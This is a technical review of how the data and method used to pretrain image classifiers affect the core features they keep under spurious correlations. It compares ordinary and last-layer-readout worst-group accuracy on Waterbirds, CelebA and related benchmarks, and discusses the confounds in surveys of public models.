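# How pretraining data and method affect the core features a network keeps under spurious correlations

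## Core features, spurious features and how recoverable accuracy is measured

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but plays no part in defining it. For example, photographs of ducks usually contain water. A network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds on such photographs can classify most of them correctly from the background alone, but it will then misclassify a duck in a field. The core feature is the information that defines the label (here, the bird's shape and plumage), and the spurious feature is the information that merely accompanies it (the background).

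Engineers usually build an image classifier by taking a network already trained on a large, general collection of images (pretraining) and adapting it to a smaller dataset, the target data. If the target data contain a spurious correlation, the choice of pretrained network may affect how much information about the core feature the adapted network encodes. To test this, researchers need datasets in which they know where the correlation lies, and a way to measure what the network's internal features contain separately from its predictions.

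### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, one of the standard datasets, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined bird photographs from one collection with landscape backgrounds from another and labeled each image "waterbird" or "landbird". The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

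Take a classifier that ignores the bird and outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, which is 95.0% of them, and wrong on all of the other 240. Average accuracy barely registers the failure. For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(m) = \min_{g}\ \Pr\left[\,m(x)=y \mid (x,y)\ \text{in group}\ g\,\right]$$

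The background classifier has a WGA of 0%. It would do no better than chance on the validation images that come with Waterbirds, because each kind of bird appears in them about equally often on land and on water.

Real networks do better than this caricature, though not by as much as one would hope. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that most of this literature uses, with empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss without correcting for groups. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its WGA was 60.0%. The perfect training score means little here, since a large network can memorise 56 images without learning anything that applies to new ones.

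Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the same problem as a factorisation. They split an image $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$ such as the background, and apply Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor should be the same in training and deployment. The problem is the second factor, which rises above one when an attribute appears with a label more often than it otherwise would. As a rough illustration, 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set have water backgrounds, compared with 26% of all training images. The third factor covers class imbalance, a separate problem that Waterbirds also has, with more than three landbirds for every waterbird. Either problem can cause a low WGA.

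### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Women make up 94% of the blond class, but most women in the data are not blond, so the correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. The best rule based on gender alone would label everyone "not blond" and be 85% accurate. Gender lowers accuracy on blond men when a network combines it with hair and treats a male face as evidence against "blond". The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified 41.1% of blond men correctly.

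WILDS-FMOW consists of satellite images with 62 categories of building or land use. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes it, scores a model by its accuracy on the worst of five world regions, so each group is a region rather than a pairing of label and region. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the worst region is generally Africa, which supplies about 2% of the training set. In the chest X-ray benchmark, CXR-14, the task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the positive images show a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, so a network can succeed by detecting the drain. MultiNLI is a text dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions.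 The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

Pretraining on everyday photographs prepares a network better for some of these tasks than for others. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that satellite and X-ray images do not resemble the photographs in ImageNet, the labelled collection used to pretrain most vision models. A network therefore has to learn the relevant features from the target data. By contrast, many of the Waterbirds species are classes in the larger version of ImageNet, so pretraining on it already trains a network to recognise the core feature.

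How far does a result on one benchmark carry to another? Not very far, it seems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the scores of 22 training methods across datasets and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA. They also estimated how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. Their statistic is

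$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid \text{ERM model})}$$

where the reweighted model counts each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A large $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. CelebA has a $K$ of 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, but MultiNLI comes out at −0.15. It also failed their check that benchmarks with similar $K$ should rank methods similarly. Yang and colleagues reach a compatible verdict by another route, since they classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance (some attributes are rare) and not of spurious correlation. MultiNLI is best treated as a side witness on these questions.

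### Refitting the last layer

The network $m = h \circ e$ consists of a backbone $e$ and a classifier $h$. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50), and the classifier is a single linear layer that takes a weighted sum of the features for each class. WGA can be low because the features lack information about the bird, or because they contain it but the classifier gives too much weight to the background.

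Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found strong signs of the second. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, so the background always matched the label. Its WGA on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. They also found that the network's score for a full image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the last layer, changing that layer's weights should be enough to reduce one of them.

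Their procedure for doing so is deep feature reweighting (DFR). In the version that most later work uses, it runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the target data in the ordinary way. Then freeze the backbone, throw away the classifier and save the features of every validation and test image.
2. Balance the held-out data. Keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images in each of four groups, or 532.
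3. Rescale each feature to zero mean and unit standard deviation.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For features $z_i$ and labels $y_i=\pm1$, this means minimising

$$\|w\|_1 + C\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The regularization parameter $C$ is chosen by fitting on one half of the validation data and checking worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the other half, and the weights are then refit on all of the validation data. This fit is repeated on ten random balanced subsets, the ten sets of weights are averaged, and WGA is measured on the test set.

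Measured accuracy depends on how the regression is fitted. With about 500 images and 2,048 features, an unpenalised regression can easily overfit, and Kirichenko and colleagues got 87.7% on Waterbirds without the L1 penalty and 92.9% with it. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%. Accuracy on CelebA also fell from 88.3% to 80.7% when they balanced and reused the training images instead of using held-out ones. They attribute this drop to the backbone having already fitted the minority images it trained on, which makes the features of those images unlike the features of new ones.

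Retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced validation set gave a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. The balanced images alone therefore can't explain a high readout accuracy on Waterbirds, but a few hundred balanced portraits are enough to teach a network much of what it needs to classify hair colour on CelebA. A readout WGA in the high 80s is thus weaker evidence that the backbone kept the core features on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

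### Ordinary WGA and readout WGA

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR, originally a remedy, as a measurement. They trained each network with ERM, then recorded its WGA with its original classifier (ordinary WGA) and after the balanced refit (readout WGA). The table gives their results for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the first three benchmarks, a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) on the X-rays, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI.

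| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Smallest training group | Ordinary WGA | Readout WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 56 | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| CelebA | gender | 1,387 | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| WILDS-FMOW | world region | 1,582 | 31.4% | 41.6% |
| CXR-14 | chest drain | unknown | 68.8 (AUC) | 71.6 (AUC) |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 1,521 | 67.5% | 72.6% |

Both columns use the same backbone. On Waterbirds, the finished classifier's accuracy on its worst group is 68.9%, which is what matters for deployment. The 91.1% figure estimates how well a linear classifier could do with the same features if the background no longer predicted the label. The 22-point difference comes from the last layer.

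Ordinary WGA and readout WGA can also change independently. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network under eight settings of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation. Ordinary WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while readout WGA stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%, and the network with the best ordinary WGA had one of the lower readouts (89.5%). Training settings would therefore add a good deal of noise to a comparison of pretrained models on ordinary WGA alone. The pattern is similar for group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Izmailov and colleagues found that group DRO with early stopping raised ordinary WGA on Waterbirds to 90.7%, but the readout WGA from its backbone was 89.9%, no better than after ERM.

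The readout has a slightly different meaning for two rows of the table, the X-ray data and WILDS-FMOW. The X-ray data contain no healthy patients with a chest drain, so one of the four groups is empty, and Izmailov and colleagues fitted the regression on the whole validation set without balancing. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, and took the lower of the values for patients with and without a drain. On WILDS-FMOW they balanced the regions, but the aim was to perform well on rare regions, not to make the classifier ignore region. The validation images are also closer in time to the test images than the training images are, so part of the ten-point gain probably comes from adapting to newer images.

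The same method can measure the spurious feature if the balanced regression is fitted on the frozen backbone to predict the background (or the gender, or the region) instead of the label. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues predicted the background from the features of a network trained without augmentation with a WGA of 91.4%, which is about as high as the WGA usually is for the bird. A backbone can therefore score high on the core feature and still retain the spurious one. Measuring both can show which of them a given kind of pretraining or fine-tuning strengthens.

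### Limits of the readout

DFR needs group labels for at least a few hundred held-out images. Kirichenko and colleagues rightly reply that nearly every competing method already uses such labels to tune its settings, but the requirement still makes DFR awkward to use for correlations that nobody has noticed yet. It matters less for comparing backbones, because every backbone gets the same labelled images and ERM never uses them.

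DFR also measures only what a linear classifier can extract. A backbone might encode the bird in a form that a small nonlinear network could decode but a linear classifier could not, and DFR would miss that information. Even among linear classifiers, DFR may not find the best one, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. The L1 penalty alone added five points on Waterbirds, which is a reason to be wary of differences of one or two points between pretrained models, particularly when the models produce different numbers of features.

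A feature can also be decodable even though the network did not learn it from the target data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with composite images, in which the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 (the spurious feature) and the bottom half showed the core feature. They trained a network on the top halves only, then fitted a readout for the bottom halves, which the network had never seen. The readout was 92.1% accurate at telling coats from dresses, but only 61.4% accurate at telling cars from trucks. Generic features can therefore support quite accurate readouts when the classes are easy to tell apart. A pretrained backbone normally starts with such features, and only a readout taken before any training on the target data can distinguish them from features learned during that training.

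Yang and colleagues found that raising WGA can lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes.

### The families of pretraining

Pretraining methods differ in their data and in their objective, the quantity that training improves. The objective determines which information is useful for a network to encode, and none of the usual objectives explicitly distinguishes core features from spurious ones.

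**Supervised pretraining** uses images with human-checked labels. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k (some papers write 22k) has about 14 million in about 21,800 classes. Encoding whatever separates the classes lowers the training loss, and finer classes require finer distinctions. The network can also use context that helps predict the class. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues note that most ImageNet images labeled "butterfly" also show flowers.

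**Weakly supervised pretraining** replaces checked labels with noisy ones that come with the images. The SWAG models, for example, are trained to predict the hashtags on social media pictures. Hashtags name places and occasions as well as objects, so the objective rewards features for all three. Far more images come with hashtags than anyone could label by hand.

**Language-supervised pretraining**, such as CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together so that each image matches its own caption better than other images' captions. This rewards the image network for encoding anything that captions tend to mention. For example, if people write "a duck on a lake", the network is rewarded for encoding the lake as well as the duck.

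**Self-supervised pretraining** uses no labels or captions. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping and colour changes, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping different images apart. Barlow Twins also compares two altered copies, but trains each feature to agree across the copies and different features not to duplicate one another. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different crop of the same image. All three methods favour information that survives cropping and recolouring, which can come from the animal or the background. Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide most of an image and train the network to fill in the missing pixels, so both the texture of the water and the outline of the bird help reduce the training error.

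With **no pretraining**, or training from scratch, the network starts from random weights and learns all its features from the target data. Researchers can adapt a pretrained network to the target data by training only a linear classifier on top of the frozen backbone (linear probing) or by continuing to train all the weights (full fine-tuning). A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds must learn what a waterbird looks like from 1,113 images, 1,057 of which have water backgrounds.

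## Surveys of public models: ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and larger image collections

Comparing kinds of pretraining takes the least computing when researchers download pretrained networks, fine-tune each one on the target data and measure the result. Fine-tuning on 4,795 Waterbirds images takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining on 14 million images does, so much of the evidence about large collections comes from surveys of this kind. But nobody built these networks for the comparison, so two that differ in their pretraining data usually differ in something else as well.

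Many of these networks are vision transformers (ViTs), the main alternative to convolutional networks such as the ResNet-50. A ViT cuts an image into square patches and processes them in layers where every patch can draw information from every other patch. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. Its design therefore assumes that nearby pixels are related, whereas a ViT has to learn such regularities from data. As this difference would suggest, ViTs depend more on the amount of pretraining data.

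### ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-21k in ordinary WGA

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six pairs of networks. The networks in each pair have the same architecture, but one was pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the other on ImageNet-21k. In the transformer pairs, the ImageNet-1k network is a DeiT, a ViT with a training recipe designed for smaller datasets. The convolutional pairs come from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets in which "R50x3", for example, means 50 layers at three times the usual width. The table gives ordinary WGA, in per cent.

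| Architecture | Parameters | Waterbirds, 1k | Waterbirds, 21k | CelebA grey hair, 1k | CelebA grey hair, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base (ViT-B/16, DeiT-B) | 86.1M | 44.6 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Transformer, small | 21.8M | 46.7 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6M | 41.8 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| BiT R50x3 | 211M | 60.3 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5M | 64.9 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
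| BiT R50x1 | 23.5M | 63.5 | 75.1 | 90.9 | 87.7 |

On Waterbirds, the larger collection helped in all six pairs. The base transformer gained 44.7 points and the widest BiT model 20.2, while the two narrower BiT models gained about 12 each. The ImageNet-21k scores had standard deviations of two points or less over three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain gains of this size.

Bigger networks also did better in both families when pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but mostly not when pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Among the BiT models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the one with 211 million parameters scored three points below the one with a ninth as many.

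Ghosal and colleagues tested more directly whether the networks used the background. They pasted each bird onto a water scene and a land scene and counted how often a correct prediction stayed correct when the background changed. It did so 93.9% of the time for the base transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 71.9% of the time for its ImageNet-1k counterpart. They used 11,788 pairs, which matches the total number of images in Waterbirds, so the test presumably includes birds from the training set and somewhat inflates every network's score.

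The extra pretraining data apparently helped these networks learn more from very few counterexamples, though they still needed some. Apart from the tiny transformer, every ImageNet-21k network classified all of the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but the networks differed in how well they generalized from those 56 to new images. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the 56, the smallest BiT model fell to roughly chance level. The small transformer also got worse, but it held up better.

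A network with a good WGA can still respond to the background. Ghosal and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned networks on landscapes with no bird in them, to see whether their confidence scores would be lower than for bird photographs. The widest BiT model had a WGA of 80.5%, but it scored a bird photograph above an empty landscape only 59.0% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The base transformer did so 91.0% of the time. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so pretraining data alone can't account for the difference.

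The gains were far smaller on CelebA. Ghosal and colleagues had the networks predict grey hair instead of the usual blond hair, which makes the numbers easy to misread. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training images, 3,208 are men. That is an 80% skew, compared with 94% for blond hair, and the problem is much easier. The lowest WGA in the table is 84.6%, whereas a ResNet-50 with ordinary training classifies fewer than half of the blond men correctly.

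Switching to ImageNet-21k raised WGA on grey hair by 6.0 points for the base transformer and by 1.5 for the widest BiT model. Ghosal and colleagues describe the effect on BiT models as a marginal improvement, but the other two BiT models lost 0.4 and 3.2 points. The tiny transformer also lost a point, though another table in the paper gives its ImageNet-21k score as 88.6% with a standard deviation of 3.9, which would make the change a gain. The scores may have had little room to rise, or the additional classes in ImageNet-21k may add little to what a network learns about hair. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

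### In-distribution accuracy as a guide to the readout

These scores all depend on the classifier that each network learned during fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the ImageNet-21k networks encoded more about the bird or only gave the bird more weight. Izmailov and colleagues measured both readout WGA and ordinary WGA for many more networks, with 78 on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and chest X-rays. Their collection includes convolutional networks from AlexNet (2012) to the modern ConvNeXt, supervised ViTs of several sizes, and self-supervised ViTs trained with DINO and MAE. It has no CLIP or SWAG models, so it provides no evidence about pretraining on captions or hashtags.

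For each network they also recorded in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on test images weighted to resemble the training set:

$$A_{\text{in}}=\sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the test accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the training data. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted readout WGA against this number, the networks lay close to a straight line,

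$$\text{readout WGA}\approx\alpha+\beta A_{\text{in}}$$

with a different $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dataset. The relation held on Waterbirds, CelebA and WILDS-FMOW. The networks that did best on data like the training data also had the best readouts, and transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend.

This is a little surprising, because the minority groups barely affect in-distribution accuracy. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land by 20 points would raise $A_{\text{in}}$ by less than a quarter of a point, so the relation doesn't arise only because both numbers include the worst group. A likelier reason is that a classifier that uses only the background already reaches 95% in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, and a network can exceed that only by recognising some birds. Differences above 95% would then mostly reflect how well each network recognises birds, which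 the readout also measures.

Ordinary WGA followed in-distribution accuracy less closely on the two standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, many networks of differing accuracy had an ordinary WGA of around 20%. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the best ordinary WGA, 51%, although its in-distribution accuracy (95.45%) was lower than that of the largest ConvNeXt (96.2%). Ordinary WGA is a poor basis for choosing a backbone if the last layer will be refit.

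The best readouts on Waterbirds and CelebA came from a ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k) and then on ImageNet-1k. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, compared with 91.1% and 89.4% for the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. On the satellite images, a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 50.6%, nine points above the ResNet-50. But the architecture and the pretraining data changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from ImageNet-22k.

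The same ConvNeXt-Large, a convolutional network, had an ordinary WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds, nearly equal to the base transformer's 89.3%. This casts some doubt on Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion that large pretrained ViTs are robust partly because of attention, which lets distant patches exchange information. Their evidence is that WGA fell when they restricted attention to nearby patches at test time, but this restriction would probably damage a network trained without it, whether or not attention explains its robustness.

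Readout scores did not follow in-distribution performance on the chest X-rays, although they did follow in-distribution accuracy on the three benchmarks where Izmailov and colleagues could balance the refit data. This is probably because the X-ray refit used unbalanced data. No healthy patient in the collection has a chest drain, so a classifier is never wrong to treat a drain as a sign of disease, and the researchers didn't want to remove that cue. The refit often failed to improve on the original classifier. The regression also had only 504 positive images to learn from, among 11,218.

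### SWAG, CLIP and the self-supervised networks

The appendix to *Change is Hard* has the widest comparison of pretraining data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned eleven public networks, five ResNet-50s and six base-size ViTs (ViT-B), each on three image datasets. One of the ViTs was pretrained on SWAG's 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and their hashtags. Two others were the image networks from CLIP models. OpenAI trained one of these on 400 million captioned images, and the other was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2.32 billion. The table gives ordinary and readout WGA, in per cent, for the runs whose training settings were chosen using group labels.

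| Backbone | Pretraining | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, readout | CheXpert, ordinary | CheXpert, readout | NICO++, ordinary | NICO++, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 76.5 | 90.2 | 59.2 | 72.2 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 74.5 | 90.2 | 51.4 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins, ImageNet-1k | 67.3 | 88.3 | 46.2 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
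| ResNet-50 | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 72.9 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 72.8 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, ImageNet-1k | 70.1 | 81.2 | 47.9 | 74.8 | 30.0 | 16.0 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 51.2 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 70.1 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 69.9 | 87.2 | 47.5 | 69.1 | 48.0 | 18.0 |
| ViT-B | Weakly supervised, SWAG | 82.7 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 34.0 |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 63.9 | 90.2 | 43.4 | 72.4 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
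| ViT-B | CLIP, OpenAI data | 40.4 | 78.2 | 42.2 | 68.8 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, LAION-2B | 39.6 | 75.5 | 49.2 | 69.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Only Waterbirds tests for a strong spurious correlation. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect any disease. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or water, with some object-context pairs missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues used Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly the attribute and label are associated in each dataset. They got 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.20 for NICO++ and 0.03 for CheXpert. A network would therefore gain almost nothing by using the attribute as a shortcut on CheXpert.

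The NICO++ scores also look very noisy, because WGA is the minimum over hundreds of groups with about 50 test images each, and a single group that scores low by chance sets the result. The refit usually lowered WGA on NICO++, in one case to zero, which fits Yang and colleagues' general finding that refitting the classifier does not help with unseen pairings. These columns are useful for checking how far the Waterbirds results generalize, but they provide little evidence about core and spurious features.

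On Waterbirds, readout worst-group accuracy (WGA) ranges from 75.5% to 90.2% across the eleven networks, a much narrower spread than ordinary WGA, which ranges from 39.6% to 82.7%. Both supervised ResNet-50s and the ViT-B trained with DINO on ImageNet-1k without labels tie for the highest readout WGA. The SWAG ViT has by far the highest ordinary WGA but only the sixth-highest readout WGA.

The two CLIP networks rank last on both measures, even though they were trained on far more images than the ImageNet models. Yang and colleagues kept only CLIP's image encoder and fine-tuned it like any other backbone, so these rows describe CLIP as a starting point for fine-tuning. They don't test the way CLIP was designed to classify images, which is by comparing them with written descriptions.

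### How much of the gain remains in the readout

Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining dataset has by far the biggest effect on WGA, and that moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k to SWAG almost always helps on Waterbirds and NICO++. They ran their grid of experiments twice, which allows a test of this claim. The second time, they used no group labels and chose the settings by worst-class accuracy. The DFR refit then balances classes instead of groups, which would ordinarily make the readout unreliable. It makes little difference on Waterbirds, because each kind of bird appears about equally often on both backgrounds in the validation set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The table gives the change in Waterbirds WGA, in percentage points, from a change of pretraining data.

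| Backbone | Change of data | Ordinary, labels used | Readout, labels used | Ordinary, no labels | Readout, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k | +18.7 | +6.8 | +20.5 | +7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k | −2.0 | 0.0 | +7.5 | −1.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k to SWAG | +12.8 | +0.3 | +12.8 | −0.3 |

Measured in points, a little over a third of the ViT's gain from ImageNet-21k appears in the readout. But points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, and the two improvements are about equal in proportional terms. ImageNet-21k removed 38% of the ViT's worst-group errors under ordinary training and 35% in the readout. By either measure, the ImageNet-21k ViT seems to encode the bird in a form that a linear classifier can use better.

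This pattern does not hold for the ResNet-50. Its readout was 90.2% with either collection when Yang and colleagues used group labels, and slightly lower with ImageNet-21k when they did not. Whether ImageNet-21k raises or lowers its ordinary WGA is unclear, because the two versions of the grid use different rules to select a run. The ImageNet-1k network scores 76.5% in one version and 67.0% in the other. The ImageNet-21k network scores 74.5% in both, which is 2 points worse than ImageNet-1k in the first version and 7.5 points better in the second.

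SWAG shows most clearly why ordinary WGA can mislead here. Pretraining the ViT on 3.6 billion hashtagged pictures instead of ImageNet-21k removed more than 40% of its ordinary worst-group errors but left its readout accuracy unchanged. As far as a linear classifier can detect, the features became no more informative about the bird, but ordinary training made better use of them. Perhaps the bird is a more prominent part of the SWAG features, so a classifier picks it up sooner and relies less on the background. That would help anyone who can't collect balanced data for a refit.

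There is a good case that the pretraining dataset matters most for ordinary WGA, but it does not matter most for the readout. Moving the supervised ViT-B from ImageNet-1k to SWAG raises ordinary WGA by 31.5 points, though replacing the ViT-B with a ResNet-50 and keeping ImageNet-1k raises it by 25.3. Pretraining the ViT-B on ImageNet-1k with DINO instead of supervision raises the readout by 9.8 points, which is more than either ImageNet-21k or SWAG adds. Replacing the supervised ViT-B with a supervised ResNet-50 also adds 9.8. The low CLIP scores are further evidence against any simple rule that more images mean better features.

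Two of these patterns also appear outside the study of spurious correlations. In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues compared public backbones on classification, object detection, image retrieval and unfamiliar kinds of image, in more than 1,500 training runs. They found that ViTs are more sensitive than convolutional networks to the amount of pretraining data, which matches the contrast between the ViT-B and the ResNet-50 above. They also found that supervised backbones lead overall because they tend to be trained on larger datasets, but that self-supervised ones do better when the datasets are similar in size. In the Waterbirds rows, DINO likewise beats supervised pretraining on the same ImageNet-1k images for the ViT-B, but supervised pretraining narrowly beats DINO for the ResNet-50.

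### What else differs between two public models

It is hard to tell how much of the difference between two downloaded networks comes from their pretraining data. Goldblum and colleagues say that an exact like-for-like comparison of public models is infeasible, because their makers used different datasets and architectures and tuned them to different degrees. The surveys of spurious correlations have the same problem, but in some cases one can estimate how large it is.

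The base transformer's 44.7-point gain is the most striking result in this literature, but it may not come from the dataset alone. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that DeiT and ViT also differ in the image alterations used during pretraining. Some alterations may make a network rely more or less on an object's shape, and nobody has measured how much this contributes to the gain. The BiT pairs are a better guide because the two models in each pair come from the same family and share a design. They suggest that ImageNet-21k adds 12 to 20 points of ordinary WGA on Waterbirds for a convolutional network.

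Even a perfectly matched pair of models would leave the cause uncertain, since ImageNet-21k has about eleven times as many images as ImageNet-1k and about 22 times as many classes. ImageNet-21k could help because it has more images, because telling more classes apart requires finer features, or because its classes include many Waterbirds species. SWAG also changes the kind of label, from checked categories to hashtags.

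Public networks have also often been trained on more than one collection. The record-setting ConvNeXt-Large was trained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet-1k. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) tests Waterbirds on a SWAG network that had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The score of such a network reflects the whole training sequence, so it can't be attributed to the largest collection alone.

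Model size also confounds these comparisons. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than a pretrained ResNet-18, while larger networks trained from scratch did no worse than smaller ones. In a comparison of a large ImageNet-21k model with a small ImageNet-1k one, some of the apparent effect of the data would therefore come from size. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this by matching parameter counts within each pair of models. The ConvNeXt results do not separate the effects of size and data.

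Fine-tuning may matter more than any other factor on this list. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining on Waterbirds and got an ordinary WGA of 89.3%, while Yang and colleagues did the same and got 69.9%. That 19-point gap is as large as the whole gain from ImageNet-21k in Yang and colleagues' grid. The two groups may have started from different weights, but they also fine-tuned differently. Ghosal and colleagues enlarged the images to 384 pixels a side and used a high learning rate, while Yang and colleagues kept them at 224 pixels and searched over lower rates.

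The length of fine-tuning matters too. Ghosal and colleagues found that the small transformer's average test accuracy levelled off after about 30 passes through the training data, but its accuracy on minority images kept rising until about 50. They trained the base transformers for 2,000 steps and the BiT models for 500, or roughly 210 and 50 passes on Waterbirds. This difference makes the transformers' lead over BiT harder to interpret, though it doesn't affect the comparison of ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k within a pair. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, gave every network the same settings. They concede that these suited some of the ViTs badly, so their survey probably understates how well those backbones can perform.

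A readout removes the influence of the original classifier, but its result still depends on settings such as how the features are normalized. DFR normally rescales each feature separately. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that also removing the correlations between features raised DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged equally over the groups. Standard DFR might therefore underestimate the core features in a backbone whose features are strongly correlated. It is not known whether whitening would change the ranking of pretrained networks, but this uncertainty is another reason not to make much of gaps of a point or two, especially as Yang and colleagues give no error bars for their grid.

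### Newer backbones

The networks in these surveys date from 2022 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of pretraining datasets by readout WGA with current backbones, although several recent papers test newer ones for other purposes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses DINOv2 (a successor to DINO), ConvNeXt-L, CLIP and MAE backbones on Waterbirds and three similar datasets. It tests whether a strong network can learn well from a weaker one's labels, so it pairs backbones as teacher and student instead of ranking their pretraining data.

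*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) is more closely related, since it tests whether larger models trained on images and text have better WGA. It uses CelebA and UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which both the background and a second object correlate with the label. But it measures zero-shot accuracy, without any training or refit on the target data, so its scores aren't comparable with those from readouts.

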